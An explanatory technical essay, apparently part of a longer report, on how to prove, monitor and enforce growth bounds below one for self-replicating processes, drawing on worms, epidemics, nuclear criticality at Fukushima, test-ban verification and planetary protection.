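Sometimes the conditions are unknown but don't change. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats an unknown parameter as part of the state that never changes, so the weights can differ for each value of the parameter. In the example, a server can weigh twice as much as a laptop under condition A and half as much under condition B. Each unit's successors then weigh at most 80 per cent as much as the unit does under either condition. Mallik and Žikelić's software searches for formulas that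 give the weights for every parameter value in a range, but so far they have tried it on random walks and not on branching processes.

Separate weights can also be enough if conditions change rarely. *Robustness of Exponential Stability of a Class of Switched Linear Systems* (2022) describes a result of this kind for a related class of systems. In the example, switching from one set of weights to the other at most doubles the total. If each condition lasts at least four generations, the total is multiplied by at most 2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.82, from one switch to the next.

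Proving that the worm can grow takes a different kind of weights, because a failed search for the first kind is not evidence of growth. According to *On Probabilistic Parallel Programs with Process Creation and Synchronisation* (2010), a matrix has a spectral radius of at least one exactly when some weights, not all zero, make every type's successors weigh at least as much as the unit itself. Weights of 1 and 0.86 do this for Matsuoka's networked and isolated agents. *Multipartite random graphs with given degrees* (2026) suggests an even simpler proof, which is to find a loop of types whose factors multiply to more than one. Matsuoka's agents have no such loop, even though their spectral radius is 1.09.

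### Uncertain rates

Verifiers rarely know exactly how many successors each type leaves. Suppose an infected server infects between 0.6 and 0.9 laptops on a weekday. Since the weights are positive, extra successors can only raise the total weight, so a certificate that works for 0.9 works for the whole range. If the number of successors is an infection rate multiplied by the time until somebody cleans the machine, the verifier needs an upper limit on the infection rate and a lower limit on the speed of cleaning.

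A certificate with a large ε also leaves room for error. If the true numbers were all 20 per cent higher than those in the first table, the successors would weigh at most 90 per cent of a unit's own weight instead of 75 per cent. The worm would still be subcritical, but the limit on the expected total from one server would rise from 8 to 20. The certificate would fail if the true numbers were a third higher.

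Setting every rate to its upper limit can be too pessimistic if the rates cannot all be high at once. In the earlier example of two habitats, an infected host causes 0.12 infections a day in A and 0.03 in B. Suppose it spends between five and seven of its ten infectious days in A and the rest in B. Using the upper limit for each habitat separately gives seven days in A and five in B, which adds up to twelve days instead of ten and produces 0.99 infections. The true maximum is 0.93, with seven days in A and three in B.

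The verifier can avoid this by checking only the extreme combinations that are possible. If the same weights work for each of these, they also work for every blend of them, because the expected weight of successors under a blend is an average of the values at the extremes. Checking the spectral radius at each extreme does not prove the bound for blends, as the worm with two filters showed.

### Branching processes in which somebody makes choices

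A branching Markov decision process adds a controller to a branching process with several types. Each type has its own possible actions, and each action determines the probabilities of a unit's successors. In every generation, the controller chooses an action for each unit, and the units then reproduce independently. The controller can represent a defender who wants the chain to die out or an opponent who wants it to survive.

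To prove a growth bound, the verifier mainly needs the largest expected total that an opponent can cause. Linear programming computes this value exactly, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. This is essentially a search for the smallest numbers that form a valid certificate of Winkler and Katoen's kind.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes*, give an example from cloud computing. A high-priority task takes 0.1 hours and has a 30 per cent chance of producing two more like itself. Its multiplication factor is 0.6, so it leads on average to 2.5 tasks, counting itself, and 0.25 hours of work. At 50 per cent the factor is one and the expected time is infinite. Even at 30 per cent, high-priority tasks can change which server the controller should choose for an ordinary task. The ordinary task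 takes 1.6 hours on a reliable server or an average of 1.67 hours on one that often crashes. If it has a 30 per cent chance of being interrupted by a high-priority task, but only on the reliable server, its average time there rises to 1.675 hours, so the unreliable server is slightly faster.

Hahn and colleagues also show that a computer can learn the best choices by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities. The learned values converge to the true ones, but they do not provide a certificate at any particular moment.

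An opponent who wants the chain to survive may act differently from one who wants the largest expected total. Suppose one action gives a unit two successors with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, while another gives it 15 successors with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. The second action has the higher multiplication factor, 1.5 instead of 1.2, but the chance that a chain never dies out is only about 6 per cent, compared with 33 per cent under the first.

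Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2012), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes*, show how to approximate the best and worst possible extinction probabilities to any accuracy in polynomial time. A controller can be optimal without remembering the past or treating two units of the same type differently. Deciding whether the probability is at least some exact value, such as 0.99, is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, even when the process involves no choices. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that comparison. A regulator can usually avoid the exact decision by requiring a small margin.

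In a branching game, a defender and an opponent both make choices. *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations* (Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis, 2015) studies games in which each player controls different types of unit. Its example is a tumour treated with several drugs. The model can let the opponent control any cells whose response to the drugs is unknown and choose the worst response. *Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Etessami, Martinov and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which both players choose an action for every unit at the same time.

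The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a player can make an outcome certain:

| Who chooses | The chain dies out | A given type appears, or never appears |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Two players with different types | At least as hard as an old open problem about games without branching | Polynomial time |
| Two players choosing at once for every unit | At least as hard as comparing sums of square roots | Polynomial time |

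A defender can make the extinction problem easier by committing to one rule for each type in advance, such as cleaning servers daily and laptops weekly. Then only the opponent has a choice, so the verifier can look for weights by linear programming. The rule need not be optimal, as long as the weights prove that it is good enough.

The last column matters when one type is much more dangerous than the others. Weights can limit this risk too. In the earlier example of a replicator that can change, a unit leaves on average 0.792 successors of its own type and 0.008 changed ones. Give a changed unit weight 1 and the original type weight *w*. If we stop the chain at the first changed unit, its expected weight never rises as long as

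0.792*w* + 0.008 ≤ *w*

The smallest such *w* is about 0.038. Ville's inequality then implies that a chain started by one original unit has at most a 3.8 per cent chance of ever producing a changed unit.

### What the proof assumes about the world

A certificate holds only for its model, so the cautious world model that Dalrymple and colleagues call for has to include every type and environment that could occur, and its limits on reproduction must never be too low. The limits also have to hold in each environment separately, not just on average over the verifier's uncertainty, because a chain that has already grown is more likely to be in an environment that favours growth.

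Branching processes also assume that units reproduce independently, which the weight argument does not require. Suppose that in each generation there is a 0.9 per cent chance that every unit has 100 successors, and otherwise no unit has any. The factor is 0.9, even though the units all succeed or fail together. If there are a thousand units at the start, the weight argument shows that the chance of ever reaching 100,000 is at most 1 per cent. The true chance is 0.9 per cent, so the limit is nearly exact. Such an outbreak would be practically impossible if the units were independent, so a verifier who wrongly assumed independence would miss this risk.

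Competition between units is harmless too, because it only lowers the number of successors. Hahn and colleagues note that ignoring interactions is reasonable when resources are almost unlimited, as in the early stage of an epidemic. But the weight argument fails if units help one another, so that each leaves more successors when there are many of them.

### When units help one another

Suppose that a patient who gets a hospital bed infects 0.8 others on average and a patient without one infects two. There are 100 beds, and each is free again by the next generation. Up to 100 cases, the factor is 0.8. With *x* cases above 100, the average size of the next generation is

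0.8 × 100 + 2(*x* − 100) = 2*x* − 120

The next case count equals the current count, *x*, at 120 cases. An outbreak of 115 cases shrinks to 110, then 100, then 80. One of 130 cases grows to 140, 160, 200 and 280, until susceptible people start to run out. Patients help the infection spread by competing for beds. Copies of a worm would likewise help it spread if they overwhelmed the people who remove them.

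Epidemiologists call the corresponding pattern in their models, including the tuberculosis model mentioned earlier, a backward bifurcation. *Strange attractors in a dynamical system* (2021) describes how, for some values of *R*₀ below one, the disease dies out if few people are infected at the start but persists if many are.

Limited hospital capacity is one of several possible causes. *Qualitative Analysis and Optimal Control Strategy of an SIR Model* (2018) studies treatment that cannot keep up with demand. For *R*₀ slightly below one, the model can have two levels at which the number of infected people stays constant. The lower level is a tipping point, like the 120 cases in the example. Under certain conditions, outbreaks that start near the higher level settle at it. *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (2021) derives an exact condition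 for the same pattern in another model with treatment. In *Backward bifurcation, basic reinfection number and robustness of a SEIRE epidemic model* (2022), the pattern occurs when recovered people are easy enough to reinfect. In other models, imperfect vaccines or deaths from the disease cause it.

A factor of 0.8 at low numbers still provides some protection. The weight argument holds as long as there are no more than 100 cases, so an outbreak that starts with one case has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever exceeding 100. If patients infect others independently and the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the chance is below one in 10¹⁸. The proof of this smaller bound replaces the total weight with 1.538ˣ, where *x* is the number of cases, because the expected value of 1.538ˣ never rises either.

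Such a small number is misleading if many cases can arrive together. A group of 130 infected travellers would start above the tipping point. With steady arrivals and a factor of 0.8, the number of cases settles at five times the number of arrivals per generation, so more than 20 arrivals per generation would also fill the beds and start uncontrolled growth.

Delay also makes an outbreak harder to stop. At 130 cases, cutting all transmission by a little over 7 per cent makes case numbers fall. At 280 cases, the cut must exceed 36 per cent, which lowers the factor for patients with beds to about 0.51. Restoring the growth bound that would have prevented the outbreak may therefore not end it.

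*Backward Bifurcation and Control in Transmission Dynamics of Arboviral Diseases* (2015) shows that there is a lower threshold, below which the disease cannot persist at any level. A regulator could set the growth bound at that threshold instead of at one. In the hospital example, halving all transmission would lower the factor to 0.4 for patients with beds and to one for those without. An outbreak of *x* cases, where *x* is more than 100, would then lead to *x* − 60 cases in the next generation, so every outbreak would shrink. But a growth bound of 0.4 is very strict. Adding beds may be cheaper, since 1,000 beds would raise the tipping point to 1,200 cases without changing the original factors.

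### Which assumptions can be tested

Researchers can test for mutual help by releasing 1, 10 and 100 copies of a harmless program on a closed network and comparing the number of successors per copy. But in the hospital example, such tests would give a factor of 0.8 every time, because the effect begins only above 100 cases. To rule out mutual help at larger numbers, the verifier has to know what limits the spread at small numbers, such as the number of beds.

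Limits on reproduction are easier to test, and a verifier can keep testing them after the replicator is in use. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bets against the certificate. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes some of it on the next observed weight being higher than the certificate allows. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the monitor ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5 per cent, so a valid certificate rarely triggers an alarm set at that level.

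In the first worm example, a monitor that stakes everything would multiply its money in each generation by the ratio of the new total weight to 0.75 times the old weight. If the weight grew by 10 per cent per generation, the monitor would raise the alarm after eight generations, when the weight had slightly more than doubled. The monitor would need to observe every infected machine, since missed infections would make the certificate look valid.

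A monitor also tests only the conditions that occur while it is running. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that is more likely to slip on a slope than its designers assumed. Until the robot reaches the slope, its movements fit the certificate. Similarly, data from ordinary weekdays and weekends cannot show how the worm would spread if an administrator turned off a filter. Somebody has to decide whether that could happen and, if so, include it in the model, and the same is true of types that nobody has seen yet.

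## Monitoring and outside inspection: can anyone tell that the factor is below one?

The monitor that bets against a certificate has to observe every infected machine. In a tank, where nobody can count every neutron, a detector that catches a small, fixed share of them is enough to follow changes in *k*. This works for an operator who has access to the system while it runs. An outside inspector may see only what is left after it has run, and the party being inspected may be hiding something.

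### Counting neutrons from a steady source

If a source adds *S* neutrons per generation to a subcritical assembly, the population settles at *S*/(1 − *k*), by the earlier formula for steady leakage. A laboratory guide from BME (2020), the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, multiplies this by a constant *c*, which covers the detector's position and efficiency:

count rate = *cS*/(1 − *k*)

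The count therefore doubles whenever the distance between *k* and one halves, for example when *k* rises from 0.90 to 0.95 or from 0.95 to 0.975.

The count takes time to settle after a change. In an example from *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook, 100 neutrons enter per generation and *k* is 0.6. The population is 100 in the first generation, 160 in the second and 196 in the third, and it approaches 250. The gap between the population and its final level is multiplied by *k* each generation, so it falls to 1 per cent of that level in nine generations. At a *k* of 0.95, this takes 90 generations, which is a fraction of a second for neutrons and about 2.7 years for measles.

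Operators starting a reactor want to know how close they are to the critical point. The count rate rises towards infinity there, so they plot its reciprocal, which is proportional to 1 − *k*. They then extend the line to zero to find the critical point. They don't need to know *c* or *S*, because they can plot the starting count rate divided by the current one. In a worked example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*, an operator withdraws control rods, which absorb neutrons. The count rate rises from 50 per second to 192 at ten inches of withdrawal and 500 at twelve. The ratios are 0.26 and 0.10, and a line through these two points reaches zero at about 13 inches.

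The first measurements in the same example would have been misleading. At two inches the count is 55 and the ratio is 0.91, and a line from the starting point through that measurement doesn't reach zero until 22 inches. Operators therefore have to move in small steps and extend the line again after each step.

*Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, from Los Alamos, gives one reason why these plots are curved. Each piece of nuclear material brings its own source neutrons, and their importance depends on where the piece is. The plot can then overestimate the critical mass, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Shi, Zhu and Tao (2005), in *Review and Research of the Neutron Source Multiplication Method*, found experimentally that the method measures a factor that depends on the source, rather than *k*. A source at the edge of a vessel can therefore make the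 assembly look further from critical than it is.

For other replicators, the more serious difficulty is that the count also rises when *S* does, as with monkeypox when animals infect more people.

Noise methods avoid this problem by using fluctuations in the count. Neutrons from the same chain appear close together in time, so a higher *k* produces larger clumps. Suppose that source neutrons arrive independently, that the number of successors per neutron follows a Poisson distribution, and that a detector counts every neutron over periods much longer than a chain. The variance of the count divided by its mean is then 1/(1 − *k*)², which is 100 at a *k* of 0.90 and 400 at 0.95, however strong the source is. With a detector that catches one neutron in a thousand, the ratios would be only 1.1 and 1.4, and telling them apart would take many measurements.

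### The melted fuel at Fukushima

In March 2011, the fuel in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted and mixed with steel and concrete. To calculate *k* for this debris, an engineer has to know what it consists of, but there is very little to examine. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had removed about 0.9 grams by October 2026 and expected to collect several grams more the following year.

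Analysts therefore assume the worst. *Criticality control*, an overview of open problems from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), explains that where the uranium content is unknown, safety assessments use the 97–98 per cent found in intact fuel, although melting has probably diluted the uranium. They also commonly assume that about 5 per cent of the uranium is uranium-235, whereas the proportion was between 0.79 and 2.07 per cent in samples of deposits from the three reactors. These assumptions are safe but make the work slower and more expensive, so JAEA wants better data.

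TEPCO monitors the gas in the containment vessels for xenon-135, which is produced by fission. Half of it decays about every nine hours, so any found there was produced recently. The criterion for criticality is 1 becquerel (one decay per second) per cubic centimetre. 福島第一原発Watcher's *原子炉の状態 月例レポート 2026年6月* (2026), a citizens' report that relays TEPCO's data, gives 0.00114 becquerels per cubic centimetre for Unit 1 on 1 July 2026, almost 900 times below the criterion. In Units 2 and 3 the concentration was below the instruments' detection limits of 0.11 and 0.18 becquerels per cubic centimetre. JAEA considers criticality unlikely, based on the gas readings and the likely state of the debris.

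These readings are much better evidence that the debris is not critical than that it is well below critical. If the source and the ventilation stay the same, the xenon level is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* in Unit 1 were now 0.6, the xenon would reach the criterion only when 1 − *k* had shrunk almost 900-fold, at a *k* of about 0.9995. An operator who wants an earlier warning has to look for much smaller rises, which can have other causes.

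In November 2011, TEPCO detected about a hundred-thousandth of a becquerel of xenon per cubic centimetre in gas from Unit 2. The Japan Times' *Xenon means recent fission in reactor 2* (2011) reported the company's first interpretation, that some of the melted fuel might briefly have gone critical. TEPCO soon concluded that the xenon came from spontaneous fission, which happens in any such fuel without a chain reaction.

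Measuring a second gas may help to distinguish a stronger source from greater multiplication. JAEA's *Estimate the Increase of the Number of Neutrons Without Measuring Neutrons* (2024) describes simulations in which the ratio of krypton-88 to xenon-135 changed linearly with *k* and hardly depended on the geometry of the debris. This probably works for the same reason as the import formula for measles. Heavy elements such as curium start most chains by splitting spontaneously, and uranium then continues them. The two kinds of fission produce krypton and xenon in different proportions, so the ratio indicates what share of fissions were triggered by earlier ones, and this share is roughly *k*. A stronger source would increase both gases without changing the ratio. However, Riyana, Okumura and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Time dependent correlation between the criticality and short-half-life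 noble-gas fission products* that the ratio needs several hours to settle after *k* changes.

Removing the debris could raise *k* by changing its shape. In the early stages, workers will therefore only grip debris or suck it up, and will limit how much they handle. Before they cut larger amounts, they may measure how far the debris is from critical and add neutron absorbers. JAEA lists several unsolved problems, including where to put neutron detectors, what reading should stop the work, and how to fit detectors into tight spaces when they need lead shielding against gamma rays. Chips of debris could also collect in pipes and filters, far from any detector at the work site. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the plant has a system for injecting boric acid if monitoring reveals a chain reaction.

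### How much growth happens before anyone responds

Take the earlier example of steady leakage, with five units entering per generation, a factor of 0.9 and a population of 50, and suppose that the factor rises to 1.2. After *n* generations the expected population is

75 × 1.2*ⁿ* − 25

which gives 65 after one generation, 83 after two and 105 after three. To recognise this as a change, a monitor has to know how much the count normally fluctuates. If arrivals and successors follow Poisson distributions, the standard deviation at a factor of 0.9 is about 16. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at 99, typically sounds in the third generation. If successors are as unequally spread as for measles, with a κ of 0.27, the standard deviation is 32. The alarm then has to be at 147 and typically sounds in the fifth.

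A monitor with a count of the units entering can do better, because it can compare each generation with the one before. In the Poisson case, a monitor that bets on a factor of 1.2 against 0.9 typically reaches the alarm level of 20 after two generations. With a tenth as many units, it takes about seven. A growth bound is supposed to keep the population small, but a small population makes it harder to notice that the bound has failed.

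Detection is only part of the delay, because somebody also has to report the counts, believe them and act. The table shows the population when the response takes effect, and how many more units will descend from it if the response brings the factor back to 0.9.

| Generations before the response | Population at that point | Later descendants at a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 105 | 940 |
| 5 | 162 | 1,450 |
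| 10 | 439 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 2,850 | 26,000 |

If the response leaves the factor at 0.9, each unit will have nine descendants on average, so most of the harm comes after the response. Cutting the factor to 0.5 reduces that average to one. An emergency measure should therefore push the factor well below the level that was acceptable beforehand.

Ten generations of measles take 110 days, which may be enough time to organise vaccinations. A worm with one-minute generations requires an automatic response. At the same factor of 1.2, a team that needed an hour to respond would face more than four million copies, if there were enough machines to infect. To keep growth below about tenfold during that hour, the factor could not exceed 1.04 even after the bound had failed.

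### A growth bound in the nuclear test ban

Inspection becomes harder if the other party has a reason to cheat. Governments have negotiated both kinds of limit for nuclear testing. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, caps quantity by forbidding underground weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. The United States interprets this to mean that no experiment may produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, and other nuclear-armed states have largely followed that interpretation. Diplomats call this rule the zero-yield standard, but it limits the growth rate. It permits explosive experiments with plutonium as long as *k* stays below one, although every such experiment releases some nuclear energy.

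Jones and von Hippel (1997), in *Transparency Measures for Subcritical Experiments Under the CTBT*, calculated that a pure fission experiment that stayed strictly subcritical would release no more energy than 0.1 micrograms of TNT, even with a neutron source to start the chain reactions. American negotiators had defined hydronuclear tests, which are small and slightly supercritical, as those with yields below 1.8 kg of TNT. A test at that limit would release about 18 billion times as much energy as the largest subcritical one.

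Even so, nobody can tell the two apart from a distance. Satellite images show much the same activity above ground for both, and seismometer readings cannot show how much of an explosion was nuclear. In January 1996, some US officials suspected a Russian test at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, perhaps partly because seismometers had picked up a small event in the region. Later analysis showed that the event was an undersea earthquake.

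Jones and von Hippel therefore proposed measuring neutrons and gamma rays underground, next to the experiment. They considered how a host might cheat, for example by cutting power to the detector, moving it or shielding the experiment. Their suggested safeguards included a regular test signal and a device that records power cuts. They concluded that inspectors could rule out yields of more than a few grams of TNT, even with substantial shielding. But one gram is ten million times their limit for a subcritical experiment, so a slightly supercritical experiment could still go undetected.

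The limit of 0.1 micrograms also depends on how many neutrons start the chains. Jones and von Hippel assumed a commercial neutron source and noted that some reactors could supply far more. *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites* (von Hippel, 2020) describes planned American experiments that would reach a *k* of about 0.95 and yield about 0.07 milligrams. That is 700 times the 1997 limit, so a yield limit based on the old calculation would have forbidden these experiments even though they would be subcritical.

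### What inspectors can learn from the debris

Inspectors who arrive after an experiment can still measure gamma rays from the radioactive debris in the containment vessel. In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 66 million such measurements, varying the yield, the amount of plutonium, the thickness of the vessel, the time since the experiment and other conditions that inspectors might not know. They then trained software to estimate the yield from the relative strength of gamma rays from fission products and plutonium. For measurements taken between a month and a year after an experiment, the software's estimates had a mean relative error of 12.4 per cent.

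The software could also classify a yield as above or below a chosen threshold, and most of its errors were for yields close to that threshold. With the threshold at 10 kg, it wrongly classified 13 per cent of simulated tests at 9 kg as above it and 2 per cent of those at 13 kg as below it.

All these figures come from simulations, and the researchers do not expect governments to release data from real tests. The software also performed badly on conditions outside its training range. Nobody can estimate the software's bias without experimental data, so the real error could be well above 12.4 per cent.

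The debris doesn't directly show whether the chain reaction was subcritical. The amount of fission products depends on the total number of fissions, and many combinations of starting neutrons (*N*) and multiplication factor (*k*) can produce the same total. By the formula *N*/(1 − *k*), a thousand starting neutrons at a *k* of 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99 both lead to 10,000 on average. One neutron at a *k* above one could also reach that total, given enough generations.

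A test with a large yield must have been supercritical, because no plausible neutron source could supply enough starting neutrons for a subcritical test to reach that yield. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues put the threshold at a few tens of grams of TNT. An earlier conference poster by de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and colleagues, *Verification technologies for the zero-yield standard*, shows that a test yielding 1 kg must be supercritical, whereas one yielding 1 gram could be subcritical or supercritical. To tell which, inspectors would need to know how many fissions the neutron source started, which they might learn by examining the source equipment.

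The same reasoning works for other replicators. If an inspector knows that a laboratory released at most ten units, a growth bound of 0.9 implies an expected total of no more than 100. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a total of 10,000 or more is at most 1 per cent, so finding that many would be strong evidence of a violation. But if the laboratory could have secretly released a thousand units, the expected total could be 10,000 even if the replicator satisfies the bound.

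### Accusations that nobody can settle

In 2019, the US Defense Intelligence Agency alleged that Russia had conducted nuclear tests "that have created nuclear yield", without giving dates. According to de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues, the US allegations that year concerned very low-yield supercritical tests and possibly included China. In February 2026, the US government published more details of its accusation against China. Russia and China deny breaking the ban.

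Outsiders have no way to check that the factor stayed below one. The international monitoring network can detect explosions above 100 tons of TNT worldwide and smaller ones in some regions, but not tests this small. The treaty allows short-notice inspections only once it enters into force, and it has not, because the United States and China never ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Voluntary visits have not replaced inspections. Von Hippel recounts that physicists from Los Alamos visited China's test site ten times between 1990 and 2001, but the US Department of Energy vetoed a return visit to the American site. China then lost interest in transparency unless the United States went first.

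The parties may disagree about what counts as a violation. The US State Department has acknowledged that the nuclear-armed states never documented an agreed definition of "nuclear explosion". In 1995, a British ambassador said that the treaty should allow no release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small", and in 2005 Russia's chief negotiator said that it permitted only purely chemical explosions. Taken literally, both statements would rule out the planned American experiments at a *k* of 0.95, which the American definition allows.

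### A yield threshold or a limit on k

De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that a yield threshold might be easier to verify than the zero-yield standard, because debris shows the yield. Negotiators considered a threshold in the 1990s, when the United States proposed 1.8 kg and the United Kingdom 45 kg. The researchers are fairly confident that a threshold of about one gram would make tests useless to an inexperienced country trying to develop new warheads, but they are unsure how far it would restrain the established nuclear powers. A threshold in milligrams might restrain them more but would be harder to verify.

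There are good reasons to keep the stricter rule. A threshold would legalise some supercritical tests, from which experienced weapons laboratories could gather data. It would also be easy to exceed by mistake. Jones and von Hippel point out that small design changes have a very large effect on the yield of hydronuclear tests, so a test could greatly exceed its planned yield. An experiment designed to be safely subcritical doesn't carry this risk. Von Hippel's comparison of costs is an argument against the stricter rule. In his view, the United States is spending more than a billion dollars on subcritical experiments to learn what Russia or China could learn much more cheaply from hydronuclear tests. If nobody can verify a strict rule, the parties that obey it also have a reason to suspect the others.

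Governments could keep the limit on *k* and use yield as evidence of whether a test broke it. Inspectors would treat any yield above a few tens of grams as proof of a violation. For smaller yields, they would ask the host to show how many neutrons started the reaction, and they would not report a host that refused as compliant. Some small supercritical tests would still go undetected, but they would remain illegal, and no government could defend one by saying that its yield was below a threshold.

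## Quantity caps that enforce a growth bound or replace it

Inspectors can estimate the yield of a nuclear test more easily than its multiplication factor. Regulators and engineers in other fields have faced the same difficulty and have often limited something they can count instead. Some caps keep the factor below one by restricting what each unit needs to reproduce. Others restrict how many units arrive, usually because nobody knows how well those units would multiply.

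### Limiting the attempts of each infected machine

The cap of 10,000 addresses that would hold Code Red's factor to about 0.83 is one case of a general rule from Sellke and colleagues. If a share *p* of all addresses belongs to vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tries *M* addresses at random, it infects *Mp* others on average, so the worm is certain to die out if *M* is at most 1/*p*.

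Code Red could infect about 360,000 machines among 2³², or 4.3 billion, possible addresses. This makes *p* about 0.000084 and the highest permissible *M* about 11,930. For Slammer, a 2003 worm with about 120,000 vulnerable machines, the highest permissible *M* is 35,791. These caps only bring the factor down to one, where the expected total number of infections is still infinite. A growth bound of 0.9 would lower the cap for Code Red to about 10,700.

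The cap limits the total number of addresses a machine can contact over several weeks, regardless of speed. An older defence limited each machine to one new address per second. At that rate an infected machine can still try 11,930 addresses in 3.3 hours, so the factor stays below one only if somebody cleans the machine before then. With the cap, a slow worm takes longer to reach the limit but gets no extra attempts.

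When a machine reaches the cap, administrators disconnect it and check it for infection before giving it a new allowance. They also check every machine at the end of the period. An infected machine that passes a check gets a new allowance, so the factor depends on the share of infections the checks miss. If that share is *m*, the factor becomes *Mp*/(1 − *m*). Code Red could grow if the checks missed more than 16 per cent of infections with a cap of 10,000, or more than 58 per cent with a cap of 5,000.

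Sellke and colleagues tested whether such caps would disturb ordinary users by examining 30 days of connections from 1,645 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, none of them known to have a worm. About 97 per cent contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. A monthly cap of 5,000 would have interrupted none of them, and it would have held Code Red's multiplication factor to 0.42. An outbreak that began with ten machines would then have had a 95 per cent chance of staying within 27 machines in total. But the records date from 1993, and a modern computer probably contacts many more addresses just by loading web pages.

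Administrators also must choose the cap before they know which weakness the next worm will exploit. A cap of 5,000 works if fewer than about 860,000 machines share the weakness. A cap of 100 works for up to 43 million, but it would have interrupted about 3 per cent of the laboratory's machines within a month.

A few machines without the cap can defeat it. At Code Red's rate of about six addresses per second, an uncapped machine makes a million attempts in 46 hours and infects about 84 others. If all other machines have a cap of 5,000, the average factor exceeds one once 0.7 per cent of vulnerable machines lack it. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may need to be deployed universally to be most effective.

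The most important assumption is that the worm picks its targets at random from the whole internet. Suppose instead that half of its attempts go to its own local network of 65,536 addresses, where 200 machines are vulnerable. With a cap of 5,000 attempts, each infected machine makes 2,500 local attempts and infects about 7.6 neighbours, until few uninfected ones are left. Nearly all 200 machines become infected, and together their other attempts infect about 42 machines elsewhere, which can start the same process in new networks.

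In a 2008 version of their paper, Sellke and colleagues extended the method to worms that prefer nearby addresses. They cap only attempts to reach unused addresses, which ordinary programs have little reason to contact. If the local network in the example has 50,000 unused addresses, a worm guessing at random there hits 250 of them for every vulnerable machine it finds. A cap of 200 unused addresses would keep its factor at about 0.8. The administrator needs to know the lowest ratio of unused addresses to vulnerable machines in any network, but no longer needs to know where the worm looks. A worm that carries a list of vulnerable machines would still get through, because it makes no wrong guesses.

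### Limits on uranium and on susceptible people

Analysts calculate *k* once, with the margins described earlier, and turn the result into a limit that plant operators can check with a scale or a ruler, so operators do not calculate *k* each time they fill a container. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes such limits for common materials. These limits entered its main standard in a revision approved in 1969, according to the foreword of ANS's *Criticality Safety in Operations with Fissionable Material Outside Reactors* (1998).

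For uranyl fluoride dissolved in water, the standard allows 0.76 kg of uranium-235 in a vessel of any shape. An operator who needs to handle more can use a cylinder no more than 13.7 cm wide. Enough neutrons leak out through the sides to keep the solution subcritical however long the cylinder is. A width limit can therefore enforce a growth bound without a quantity limit.

These limits apply to one vessel at a time. ANS's *Nuclear criticality safety in operations with fissionable materials outside reactors* (2014) gives them for single units of simple shape and refers operators to another standard for groups of units. Neutrons that leak from one vessel can split atoms in nearby vessels. Suppose each vessel has a *k* of 0.8 on its own, and each neutron in it also leads to an average of 0.05 neutrons in every other vessel. The *k* for a group of *n* vessels is then 0.8 + 0.05(*n* − 1), which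 reaches 1 with the fifth vessel, so the group becomes critical even though each vessel is within its own limit. ANS's *Nuclear Criticality Safety in the Storage of Fissile Materials* (2022) therefore limits spacing as well as mass.

Vaccination targets are also caps, in this case on the number of people who can catch a disease. If a share *s* of the population is susceptible, and susceptible people are spread evenly, the factor is *R*₀*s*. To keep it below one, *s* has to be below 1/*R*₀, so the immune share has to exceed

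1 − 1/*R*₀

For measles with an *R*₀ of 15, the herd immunity threshold is 93.3 per cent. A growth bound of 0.9 raises the required immunity to 94 per cent. Since two doses of measles vaccine protect only about 97 per cent of recipients, two-dose coverage would have to reach 96.9 per cent to meet that bound if nobody had become immune through infection.

Under the same assumptions, the usual target of 95 per cent coverage would leave *R* at about 1.18, or at 0.94 if *R*₀ is 12. A health department can count vaccinations quite accurately and still not know whether it has met the growth bound, because *R*₀ for measles is uncertain. The formula also fails where unvaccinated people live close together, as they did in the Texas and Canadian outbreaks.

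### Spores on Mars

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping Earth microbes off other worlds and any alien microbes off Earth. If Earth microbes multiplied on Mars, they could make it impossible to tell whether the planet ever had life of its own. Nobody has measured any organism's multiplication factor on Mars, and a test there could cause the contamination the rules are meant to prevent.

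The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, adopted a limit of one in 10,000 for the probability of contamination in 1964. According to Conley (2022), in *Coleman-Sagan Equation*, Sidney Coleman and Carl Sagan published a way to estimate that probability the following year. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), in *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, a presentation by NASA's planetary protection office, give the version that NASA used for the Viking landers of the 1970s. For one group of organisms it is

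*P*c = *N*₀ × *P*s × *P*r × *P*g

*N*₀ is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, *P*s the chance that one survives sterilisation, *P*r the chance that it gets off the spacecraft, and *P*g the chance that it grows on Mars. The product is the expected number of organisms that grow, which is almost the same as the probability of contamination when the product is small.

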